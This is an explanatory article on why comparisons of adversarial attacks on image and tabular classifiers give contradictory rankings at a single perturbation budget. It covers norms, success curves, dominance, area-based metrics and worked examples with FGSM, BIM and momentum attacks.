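# Why ranking adversarial attacks at one perturbation budget gives contradictory results

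## Attacks, perturbation budgets and success rates

An adversarial attack slightly alters an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, to make the model misclassify it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation. Researchers use attacks mainly to measure how robust a model is. A model that stays accurate under a weak attack may still fail under a stronger one, so researchers need to know which attacks are strong. Papers that propose a new attack therefore usually compare it with older ones.

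*Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how one study can find attack A better than attack B while another finds the reverse, even though both measured correctly. The paper lists several causes, including the parameter settings each study gives its attacks. The first cause listed is that most studies compare attacks at only one or a few perturbation budgets, and the ranking may be different at other budgets.

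### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. A perturbation δ of such an image is a list of 3,072 changes, and an ℓp norm measures its size as a single number. The table applies the four commonly used norms to two perturbations of an imaginary image with only four values.

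| Norm | What it measures | (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | (0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | 0.025 |

The two perturbations have the same size in ℓ2. In ℓ0 and ℓ1 the first is smaller, and in ℓ∞ the second is. There are limits to how far the norms can disagree, which Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, wrote as a chain of inequalities for a list of d numbers:

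‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ ‖δ‖1 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖2 ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞

For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so two perturbations of equal ℓ2 length can differ in ℓ1 size by a factor of up to about 55.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation an attack may make, measured in a stated norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly divide by 255 so that values lie between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ lets all 3,072 values in the image change at once, each by up to 8 of those 255 steps, or about 0.031. A budget of 0.5 in ℓ2 limits the length of the whole perturbation rather than the change to each value. An attack can use it to change a single value by half its range, or to change every value by about 0.009, a little over two steps. Each budget therefore allows perturbations that the other forbids. The single large change exceeds the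 ℓ∞ budget, while changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

These two figures are conventions. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the current reference budgets as 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3.0 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Where it fixes a budget, the earlier *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses 1.0 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, which are respectively two and four times the current values. Budgets also depend on the pixel scale. Wu and colleagues left ImageNet pixels on the scale from 0 to 255, where an ℓ2 distance of 3 corresponds to about 0.012 on the scale from 0 to 1.

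The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if it has to produce a particular one. A white-box attacker knows the model completely and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker can only query it or work from a substitute model. Comparing success rates measured under different threat models gives little evidence of which attack is better. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warned in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that limits in ℓp norms match real attackers poorly. For example, someone disguising malware has to keep the program working but may not care how many bytes change. They still defended the norms because a precisely stated limit gives a well-defined quantity to measure.

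### Two problems an attack can solve

Attacks fall into two families according to which quantity they hold fixed. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the worst misclassification inside it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

Here x is the input, y its correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The last condition keeps every value of the altered image in the valid range. The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and, after any step that exceeds the budget, brings the perturbation back within it.

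A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification:

minimise ‖δ‖p over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

where f(x + δ) is the label the model assigns. As Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, pointed out, gradient descent cannot solve this directly, because the misclassification condition is not differentiable: the label flips abruptly from right to wrong. Attacks get round the difficulty in different ways. The Carlini–Wagner attack replaces the condition with a penalty. It minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a constant c times the margin by which the correct class still leads, and a binary search finds a suitable c. Other attacks keep a working radius for each input, which they shrink after a success and expand after a failure.

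A fixed-budget attack has no reason to keep its perturbation smaller than ε, so it often uses the whole budget to make the model confidently wrong. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for a point just across the boundary between two labels.

Neither problem can usually be solved exactly for a neural network, so both families return approximations. When an attack falls short of the exact solution, it makes the model look more robust than it is. For example, if an attack finds a successful perturbation of size 0.6, the smallest one that exists has size 0.6 or less. Scionis and colleagues therefore treat every distance an attack finds as an upper bound on the true minimum.

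### From one success rate to a curve

The attack distance, d(x), is the size of the smallest successful perturbation that a given attack finds for input x. It is zero if the model already misclassifies x, and it counts as infinite if the attack finds nothing. The attack success rate at budget ε is then the share of inputs whose attack distance is at most ε:

ASR(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε) / (number of inputs)

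Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, is 1 − ASR(ε). At ε = 0 it equals the clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Suppose an attack on ten test images produces the distances 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2. The two zeros are images that the model got wrong before any attack. Each choice of ε gives another success rate:

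| Budget ε | Inputs with d(x) ≤ ε | Success rate, all inputs | Success rate, correctly classified inputs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 40% | 25% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 9 | 90% | 87.5% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A paper that reports "60% at ε = 0.5" gives the success rate at only one budget. Plotting the success rate against ε gives the success curve, which steps up at each attack distance. The robustness curve is the success curve turned upside down, and other papers call it a security evaluation curve or a robustness–perturbation curve. A stronger attack has a higher success curve and a lower robustness curve.

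The fourth column is there because papers disagree about the denominator. Cinà and colleagues divide by all inputs, whereas Dong and colleagues, for untargeted attacks, divide by the inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack. The same attack at ε = 0.5 scores 60% under one convention and 50% under the other. Within a single model this does no harm to a ranking. If c is the clean accuracy, then

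success rate over all inputs = (1 − c) + c × success rate over correctly classified inputs

In the example, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Since c is the same for every attack on a given model, the formula scales and shifts all the success rates equally, so both conventions rank the attacks in the same order. The order may differ when the attacks are compared across models with different clean accuracy.

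It also fails under a third convention, which Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote. Some papers count an attack as successful whenever it changes the model's answer, even if that answer was already wrong. Each initially misclassified input then has its own attack distance, which can differ between attacks and so affect their ranking.

### How each kind of attack yields a curve

With a minimum-norm attack, one run is enough to draw the curve. The run gives a distance for every input, and the evaluator sorts the distances and moves a threshold along them, as in the table above.

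A fixed-budget attack gives one point per run, and the evaluator can get more points by repeating the whole attack at other budgets. Scionis and colleagues had to do this for AutoAttack, a widely used package that runs four attacks in sequence and reports robust accuracy at one ε. They ran it on each model at ten budgets, nine of them at percentiles of the distances that other attacks had found, and joined the points with straight lines.

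The alternative is to search, separately for each input, for the smallest ε at which the attack works. AttackBench, a benchmark that compares both families of attack on equal terms, starts this search in ℓ∞ at ε = 1/255. It doubles ε each time the attack fails, or halves it each time the attack succeeds, until it has one budget that fails and one that works. A binary search then narrows the gap. If the smallest working budget for an image is 5.3/255, the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, so four runs narrow the range to between 4/255 and 8/255. The procedure allows ten runs in all, and the remaining six reduce the width of that range to a sixteenth of 1/255.

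That is precise enough for any comparison of attacks, but the search has to split its computation across the ten runs. AttackBench allows 2,000 queries per input, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model, so each run gets about 200. An evaluator interested only in 8/255 could use all 2,000 at that budget. The attack may therefore look weaker at 8/255 on a curve built by search than in a study of that budget alone.

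A binary search also assumes that an attack which succeeds at one ε succeeds at every larger one. This is true of an ideal attack, since a larger budget permits everything a smaller one does, but it can be false of real attacks. FGSM always takes a step of length ε, and a longer step can skip over a narrow region of misclassification and land where the model is right again. Suppose FGSM fools the model on some image only between 2.5/255 and 3.5/255 and then again from 12/255 upwards. The doubling search tries 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 (each over 255), first succeeds at 16/255, and settles on a distance of 12/255, although the correct answer is 2.5/255. To avoid such errors, Dong and colleagues ran a line search for FGSM, scanning along the range of ε, before the binary search. They used the binary search alone for BIM, although the assumption isn't guaranteed to hold there either. In most experiments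 they set BIM's step size to 0.15 × ε, so changing the budget changes the attack's path from the first step.

Carlini and colleagues turned the rule into a diagnostic test. If an attack's success rate ever falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed. The test works only on separate runs at separate budgets. A curve drawn from attack distances can never fall, because an input that counts as a success at 2.5/255 also counts as one at every larger budget, even if the attack would have failed when run at that budget. The two methods can therefore give different curves for the same attack, so a study that publishes a curve should say which it used.

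### The median distance

Papers on minimum-norm attacks often report the median attack distance instead of a success rate. This is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the inputs, and it is 0.3 in the example with ten images. The same curve of success rate against budget gives both the median distance and the success rate at any fixed ε.

Dong and colleagues ran BIM against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.030 and a robust accuracy of 48.3% at 8/255. Since 8/255 is about 0.031, just past the median, slightly fewer than half of the images should survive at that budget, which is consistent with the measured accuracy.

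Comparing attacks at a 50% success rate is as arbitrary as comparing them at a budget of 8/255. Two attacks can have the same median perturbation size even if, at larger budgets, one breaks every remaining input and the other stops succeeding on more inputs. Cinà and colleagues objected to the median partly because it cannot reveal such a failure. The mean does include the inputs above the median, but it has no finite value if the attack fails on even one input.

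The median is also more sensitive than the success rate to the choice of denominator. In the example, the median is 0.3 over all ten images but 0.4 over the eight correctly classified ones, because half of those eight have fallen only when 60% of all ten have. Changing the denominator thus changes the height on the curve at which the median is read. If the curves of two attacks cross between those heights, the attack with the smaller median under one convention has the larger median under the other.

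*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that some attack papers report success rates at a fixed budget while others report median distances, and judged comparisons between such papers unreliable. For example, if one paper reports a 70% success rate at 8/255 (about 0.031) and another reports a median distance of 0.025, both attacks succeed on more than half of the inputs within 8/255, but these figures don't show which succeeds on more.

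## Why the success curves of two attacks cross

Each attack produces one distance per image, and the success curves of two attacks cross when neither set of distances is smaller throughout. Suppose attacks A and B are run against one model on the same four images, all of which it classifies correctly before the attacks. A finds successful perturbations at distances 1, 1, 1 and 13, while B finds one at distance 3 for every image.

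| Budget ε | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | tie |
| 2 | 75% | 0% | A |
| 4 | 75% | 100% | B |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | tie |

A leads at budgets from 1 up to 3, B leads from 3 up to 13, and they tie from 13 onwards. A study that fixes ε at 2 will therefore correctly report that A is far stronger, and a study that fixes it at 4 will correctly report that B is.

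Comparing the attacks by typical distance instead of success rate still gives contradictory rankings. A ranks first by median distance (1, versus 3 for B), but B ranks first by mean distance (3, versus 4 for A). The size of A's fourth distance affects the mean but not the median.

Some papers average the distances over successful attacks only, as *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) does. If A stopped searching at size 10, it would fail on the fourth image, and its average over successes would drop from 4 to 1, so its score would improve even though the attack had become worse. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* guards against this by reporting the success rate and a curve next to the average.

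### Dominance

In statistical terms, a success curve is the cumulative distribution function of the attack distances. Write F_A and F_B for the curves of the two attacks. A dominates B if

F_A(ε) ≥ F_B(ε) at every budget ε, and F_A(ε) > F_B(ε) at one or more budgets

This is first-order stochastic dominance, with small values counting as good. If A dominates B, B is not ahead at any budget. If the two curves differ and neither attack dominates, each is ahead at some budget, because when A does not dominate, F_A lies below F_B somewhere, and the same holds with A and B swapped.

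If two attacks are run on the same number of images, sorting each attack's distances from smallest to largest shows whether one dominates the other. A dominates B if none of A's sorted distances is larger than B's at the same rank and at least one is smaller. In the example, A has the smaller distance at the first three ranks but the larger one at the fourth, so neither attack dominates. When one attack does dominate, the mean, the median and every other percentile agree with the success rates or show a tie. On a small test set, a narrow lead can still be due to sampling error.

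Dominance depends only on the sorted distances, so an attack can dominate another without doing better on every image. Suppose one attack finds distances of 1 on a first image and 3 on a second, while another finds 4 and 2. The sorted distances are 1 and 3 for the first attack and 2 and 4 for the other, so the first dominates even though the other found the smaller perturbation on the second image. Because attacks can complement each other in this way, Scionis and colleagues argue for running several and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. They call the resulting robustness curve the attack frontier. For A and B, the frontier distances are 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the corresponding success curve is at least as high as A's and B's at every budget.

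Two curves can also cross many times. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved that for any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. The proof places data points at alternating distances from the two decision boundaries, and the same construction works for the distances of two attacks. Suppose attack C has distances 1, 4, 5 and 8, and attack D has 2, 3, 6 and 7. C is ahead at a budget of 1, D at 3, C again at 5 and D again at 7. The mean and median are 4.5 for both attacks, so they tie on the usual summaries even though the lead changes three times. The theorem establishes only that such patterns are possible, not how often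 they occur with real attacks.

Two attacks on the same model both estimate a single true curve, the one that the smallest existing perturbations would give, whereas two classifiers can have truly different robustness curves that cross. An attack that always found those smallest perturbations would do at least as well as any other attack at every budget. When the curves of two attacks cross, each attack has therefore missed a smaller perturbation on at least one image. In the example, B's result on the fourth image shows that A overshot there by at least 10, and A's results on the other three images show that B overshot by at least 2 on each.

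### The area under the curve

If no single budget is the right one for comparing attacks, an obvious remedy is to add up robust accuracy over a range of budgets and compare the totals. Wu and colleagues proposed this for attacks whose curves cross. They measured the area under the success curve, where a larger area means a stronger attack. Over budgets from 0 to E, the areas under the success curve and the robustness curve add up to E, so either gives the same ranking.

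The area under the robustness curve has a simple form. A single image contributes 1 to robust accuracy at every budget below its attack distance d(x), and 0 from there on. The area under that step, up to E, is a rectangle of height 1 whose width is d(x), or E if d(x) is larger than E. Averaging over n images gives

area up to E = (1/n) × Σ min(d(x), E)

The area is thus the mean distance, with every distance above E counted as E. It stays finite even if an attack fails on some images, because a failure also counts as E. If E exceeds every distance, the area equals the ordinary mean.

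The area for B is 3 whenever E is at least 3. The area for A is (1 + 1 + 1 + E)/4 when E is between 1 and 13. The two areas are equal when (3 + E)/4 = 3, so E = 9.

| Limit E | Area for A | Area for B | Stronger by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 2 | A |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3 | A |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 12 | 3.75 | 3 | B |
| 15 | 4 | 3 | B |

At E = 4, A has the larger area, although B's success rate at a budget of 4 is 100% and A's is 75%. Between budgets of 1 and 3, A's success rate is 75 percentage points higher than B's, which gives A a lead of 1.5 in area. Beyond 3, B recovers only 0.25 per unit of budget, so it needs six more units to catch up.

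Comparing areas therefore requires choosing a range instead of a single budget. The choice of range matters less if one attack leads over most of the plausible ranges. Wu and colleagues accepted that a range must be chosen, and advised authors to state it and fit it to the attacker they have in mind. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) divide the area by E to get an index between 0 and 1, and warn that its values are comparable only at the same E. Dividing both areas by the same E does not move the crossover at 9.

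Another approach is to choose E from the data. Cinà and colleagues, and later Scionis and colleagues, set it to the smallest budget at which the attack frontier reaches zero robust accuracy. For A and B that budget is 3, which gives areas of 1.5 for A and 3 for B. The area under the frontier is also 1.5, so A would get a perfect score on the optimality index that AttackBench computes from these areas. A's failure on the fourth image doesn't affect this score because the range ends at 3.

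A limit of this kind depends on the hardest image, however many images there are. If we add a fifth image on which A and B both need a perturbation of size 20, the frontier doesn't reach zero until 20. The areas become 7.2 for A and 6.4 for B, so B is ahead, even though the two attacks tie on the new image. If a third attack then breaks the fifth image at size 5 and does no better than A and B elsewhere, the limit falls to 5 and the areas become 2.6 for A and 3.4 for B. A is ahead again, although neither A nor B has changed.

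### Optimisers that get stuck on some images

A's distances are consistent with an optimiser that works well on most images and gets stuck on a few. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) documented how this happens in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. A gradient-based attack repeatedly changes the image in the direction that improves its loss. On some images it reaches a flat region where the gradient no longer gives a useful direction, and it stays there. They test for this failure by removing the perturbation limit. Without a limit, the attack could turn the image into any other image, including correctly recognised members of other classes, so a successful perturbation must exist. If the attack still fails, the optimiser is the cause. The attack distance for that image is infinite, and the success curve levels off below 100%. Another attack with larger typical distances but no such failures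 will overtake the first at some budget.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives figures on how often an attack does well on average but occasionally fails badly. The paper compares its minimum-norm attack, FAB, with several others on six models, three trained on CIFAR-10 and three on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each model was tested at five budgets, giving 30 cases per norm. For each case, the paper measures the gap in robust accuracy, in percentage points, between each attack and the strongest one. One of the other attacks was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes the same kind of step as BIM in ℓ∞ and usually starts from a random point near the image. FAB and PGD each had 100 random starts.

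In ℓ∞, FAB was on average 1.25 points behind the strongest attack and PGD was 1.85 behind. But in the worst case, meaning the worst combination of model and budget for each attack, FAB was 17.1 points behind and PGD only 10.7. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack was the strongest in 8 of the 30 cases, while DeepFool, a fast early attack, was never the strongest. Yet DeepFool was slightly stronger on average, leaving a robust accuracy of 58.8% against 60.7%. These figures show that an attack can do well on average and badly in some cases. They don't show which images each attack missed, so it is an inference that the same pattern holds across the images of one model.

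Croce and Hein's figures for random starts are closer to a controlled experiment, because only the number of starts differed. In ℓ1, raising the number of starts for FAB from 10 to 100 cut its average gap from 4.1 points to 0.3 and its largest gap from 21.8 to 1.6. The further starts found perturbations that the first ten had missed, so some of the failures came from where the search began.

An attack can also get stuck on nearly every input, in which case the other attack does better at every budget and the curves don't cross. Rajhans and Khawarev tested ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying the model at slightly shifted inputs, against a boosted ensemble of decision trees. Such an ensemble's output is constant over small regions, so the model returns the same value for most of the shifted inputs and the estimated gradient is zero. On a data set of phishing addresses, accuracy under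 ZOO averaged 0.980 across budgets, almost the same as the clean accuracy of 0.981. Under Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradient, it averaged 0.362. With a gap that wide and ZOO's curve almost flat, the two curves are very unlikely to cross.

Programming errors could also make the curves of two attacks cross. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last point of the search even when only an earlier point had fooled the model. This error could cause a crossing because whether the search ends on a success can depend on the image and the budget, but they didn't trace a crossing to it.

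### Step sizes that suit only some budgets

In an iterative attack, a step size that suits one budget may be too small for another. Rajhans and Khawarev provide direct evidence that this can change a ranking. They attacked a small neural network that classifies network traffic records from the UNSW-NB15 data set as normal or malicious. They rescaled each feature to have a standard deviation of 1 and tested ten budgets from 0 to 0.30 in ℓ∞. FGSM took one step of length ε. PGD took ten steps of a fixed length, and they repeated the experiment with five different lengths. The last column below is their index, the average accuracy over the range of budgets, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

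| Attack | Step length | Total length of all steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD is the weaker attack at step lengths up to 0.02 and the stronger one at 0.05 and above. Each figure comes from a single run, so the narrow gap at 0.02 is weak evidence, but the trend across the five lengths is consistent.

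Their explanation is less convincing than the measurements. They argue that PGD with a step of 0.01 falls short at small budgets because the attack clips the perturbation back to the limit after each step, and that it recovers at 0.30, where ten steps add up to the full budget. But ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, which is more than enough for a budget of 0.033 and only a third of a budget of 0.30. The attack therefore falls short at large budgets. Ten steps can reach 0.30 only if each is at least 0.03 long, and the ranking changes between step sizes of 0.02 and 0.05, as we would expect if the steps were too short.

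If the search starts from the unaltered input, PGD with ten steps of 0.01 follows the same path at every budget above 0.10, so its robustness curve is flat from there on. FGSM's step keeps growing with the budget. If PGD is ahead at small budgets, as expected of an attack that corrects its direction at each step, the two curves probably cross somewhere above 0.10. The averages in the table cannot confirm this because each combines the results from all ten budgets.

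The problem also occurs with images. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard PGD step sizes were too small for the perturbation to reach the limit, so the effective budget was well below the stated ε. The paper treats the steps as a random walk, in which T steps of length η cover a distance of about η√T, and therefore sets η = ε/√T for ℓ2. For ten steps, that is about 0.32 × ε. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend ε divided by the number of steps, or 0.1 × ε for ten steps, which reaches the limit only if all ten steps push a feature in the same direction.

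Making the step a fraction of ε adjusts it to the budget, but the best fraction still depends on the model. Croce and Hein tried six fractions on several models and budgets and chose the best on average for each norm: ε/10 in ℓ∞, ε/4 in ℓ2 and ε/2 in ℓ1. They then attacked one CIFAR-10 defence at 8/255, after scaling down the model's outputs so that the gradients did not vanish numerically. PGD left 12.9% of the images correctly classified with the chosen ℓ∞ step of ε/10, and 2.5% with ε/2. FAB, which has no step size, left 0.3%. This comparison used a single budget, so it shows that the step size matters but not whether it makes the curves cross on that model. Their later paper *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) replaces the fixed step with Auto-PGD, a part of AutoAttack that starts with a step of 2ε and halves it at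 set checkpoints if progress has stalled.

Wu and colleagues had the same problem with other parameters. For some attacks, they found no setting that was best at every perturbation size, so they drew each curve using the best setting for each part of the range. This prevents a poorly chosen parameter from causing a crossing, but it assumes an attacker who has tried every setting in advance. They also plotted a crossing between BIM and a variant with momentum. Poorly chosen parameters probably did not cause that crossing, because they had tried many settings for each attack and plotted the best results.

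### Attacks judged on a quantity they do not optimise

B's distances all equal 3, so they look like they come from a fixed-budget attack run once at ε = 3. Such attacks tend to use the whole budget, so every success has a measured size of about 3, even if a perturbation of size 0.8 would have been enough. Plotting those sizes gives a success rate of zero at every budget below 3, although the attack was never run at those budgets. If the evaluator instead searches for the smallest working budget on each image, some of B's distances may fall to 1 or lower, and A's lead at small budgets may disappear. B would still lead between 3 and 13, because A needs 13 on the fourth image. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* acknowledges that it is hard to define a fair comparison between attacks that aim at a given perturbation size and attacks that minimise it.

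Conversely, a minimum-norm attack keeps shrinking perturbations that already fit the budget, which does not raise its success rate at that ε. This is a plausible reason for such attacks to do worse at a conventional budget than their typical distances suggest, but it depends on how much of that computation could have gone into images whose perturbations were still over the budget. Carlini and colleagues recommended judging attacks with no limit on perturbation size by distance, since their success rate should always be 100%, or setting a stated limit and counting anything beyond it as a failure.

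Experiments with DeepFool show that an attack's objective affects the distances it finds. DeepFool treats the boundary between two labels as flat, jumps to its estimated position, and repeats this until the label changes. It does not pull the result back towards the original image. Croce and Hein built FAB on the same idea, adding such a pull, a step backwards after each success, and random restarts. On an MNIST model trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, each addition lowered the robustness curve. The original DeepFool was the strongest attack in none of their 30 cases in ℓ∞ and in only one of 30 in ℓ2. Its objective seems to have put it behind other attacks in nearly every case. For curves to cross, an attack with such a disadvantage also needs a compensating advantage, such as reliability on the hard images.

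Changing the norm can make two success curves cross even if the attacks stay the same. Suppose each input has only two values. Attack P finds the smallest perturbation in ℓ2, which is (1, 0) on one input and (0.71, 0.71) on another, both of length about 1. Attack Q changes both values equally and finds (0.8, 0.8) on each input, which has length 1.13, so P does at least as well as Q at every ℓ2 budget. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change, so P's perturbations have sizes 1 and 0.71, while Q's are both 0.8. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.75, P succeeds on one input and Q on neither, but at 0.9, Q succeeds on both and P still on only one.

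| | P, first input | P, second input | Q, both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Size in ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.8 |

P dominates Q in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, P leads by 50% to 0% at a budget of 0.75, but Q leads by 100% to 50% at 0.9. The curves cross because P's perturbations differ in shape from one input to the next, so changing the norm shrinks some of them more than others. Göpfert and colleagues showed that curved boundaries produce such differences. They placed all the data points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a classifier's parabolic boundary. The robustness curve is a single jump in ℓ2 but falls in several steps in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. If the boundary were flat, changing the norm would multiply every exact distance by the same constant.

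For real networks the evidence is less direct. When Croce and Hein averaged over models and budgets, they found a different runner-up to FAB in each norm: PGD in ℓ∞, the Linear Region Attack in ℓ2 and the Elastic-net Attack in ℓ1. PGD was on average 1.85 points behind the strongest attack in ℓ∞, 9.5 in ℓ2 and 20.4 in ℓ1, although they chose its step size separately for each norm. An attack's good result in one norm is therefore weak evidence that it will do well in another. These averages do not show whether the success curves of attacks designed for different norms also cross within a single norm, because that depends on how the shapes of their perturbations vary from image to image.

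## Plain and momentum iteration on CIFAR-10

In 2021, Wu and colleagues ran BIM and its momentum variant as untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and plotted their success rates at different ℓ2 perturbation sizes. The momentum variant differs only in choosing each step from a running sum of gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. It was ahead at smaller perturbations. The curves crossed when both attacks were close to 100% success, and BIM was ahead from there on.

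Two studies would disagree about which attack is stronger if one used a budget below the point where the two attacks' results cross and the other used a budget above it. Neither would be breaking an agreed rule, since Wu and colleagues surveyed gradient-based attacks and attacks that only query the model and found no common standard for comparing them.

### The update rules

FGSM dates from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. If the loss really were linear around an image, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and a single long step would be enough:

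x* = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. A pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The ℓ2 form keeps the proportions of the gradient and scales its length to ε:

x* = x + ε · ∇L(x, y) / ‖∇L(x, y)‖2

BIM, from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), drops the assumption that one gradient is enough. It starts at x₀ = x, takes a step of size α, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats this T times:

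xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Clip moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. In the version given in *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a pixel that starts at 250 with ε = 8 must stay between 242 and 255, the largest possible pixel value. Some implementations set the step size α to ε/T instead, so that T steps cannot exceed the budget. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD needs clipping because it starts from a random perturbation and its step size is unrestricted.

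The momentum attack comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running sum g, which starts at zero, and takes the sign of that sum instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖1

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Gradient magnitudes vary from step to step, so dividing by the ℓ1 norm puts all the gradients on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. At μ = 1 they all count equally, and at μ = 0 the attack is identical to BIM. For the ℓ2 form, the second line becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂.

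The table shows three steps of each attack on an imaginary image with two values, using α = 1, ε = 3 and μ = 1. For simplicity, both attacks receive the same gradients.

| Step | Scaled gradient | BIM moves by | Running sum g | Momentum moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (1, −1) | (1.3, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) | (1.9, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
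| Total | | (3, 1) | | (3, 3) |

The gradient for the second value is negative only at the second step. BIM decreases the value at that step, while the momentum attack still increases it because the sum of its gradients is positive. Both perturbations have an ℓ∞ size of 3, but their ℓ2 lengths are 3.16 for BIM and 4.24 for momentum.

### How large the reversal can be

Because the curves cross near 100%, BIM can lead only slightly after the crossing. If two curves cross at 97%, for example, the attack that leads afterwards can be ahead by at most 3 percentage points, while the other attack's earlier lead can be much larger. When each attack's distances are sorted from smallest to largest, momentum's are smaller at most ranks and BIM's are smaller among the last few.

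The original experiments with momentum show how little separates the two attacks once both nearly always succeed. Dong, Liao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers in ℓ∞ with ε = 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, using ten steps and μ = 1. They used 1,000 images that the models classified correctly, so 0.1 percentage points is one image. These are the white-box success rates:

| Network | FGSM | BIM | Momentum |
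|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

BIM leads by one image on each of the last two networks, which is almost no evidence of which attack is stronger. The lead also has little to do with the purpose of momentum, which was to make perturbations transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect. Perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% of the time with BIM.

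They also varied ε from 1 to 40 on Inception v3, with a step size of 1, so a larger budget also meant more steps. The white-box curves of BIM and momentum overlapped, and both soon reached 100%. FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets, which they attributed mainly to the linear assumption failing over long steps. The curves of the two iterative attacks therefore do not visibly cross in this ℓ∞ experiment, although its networks and images differ from those in CIFAR-10 studies.

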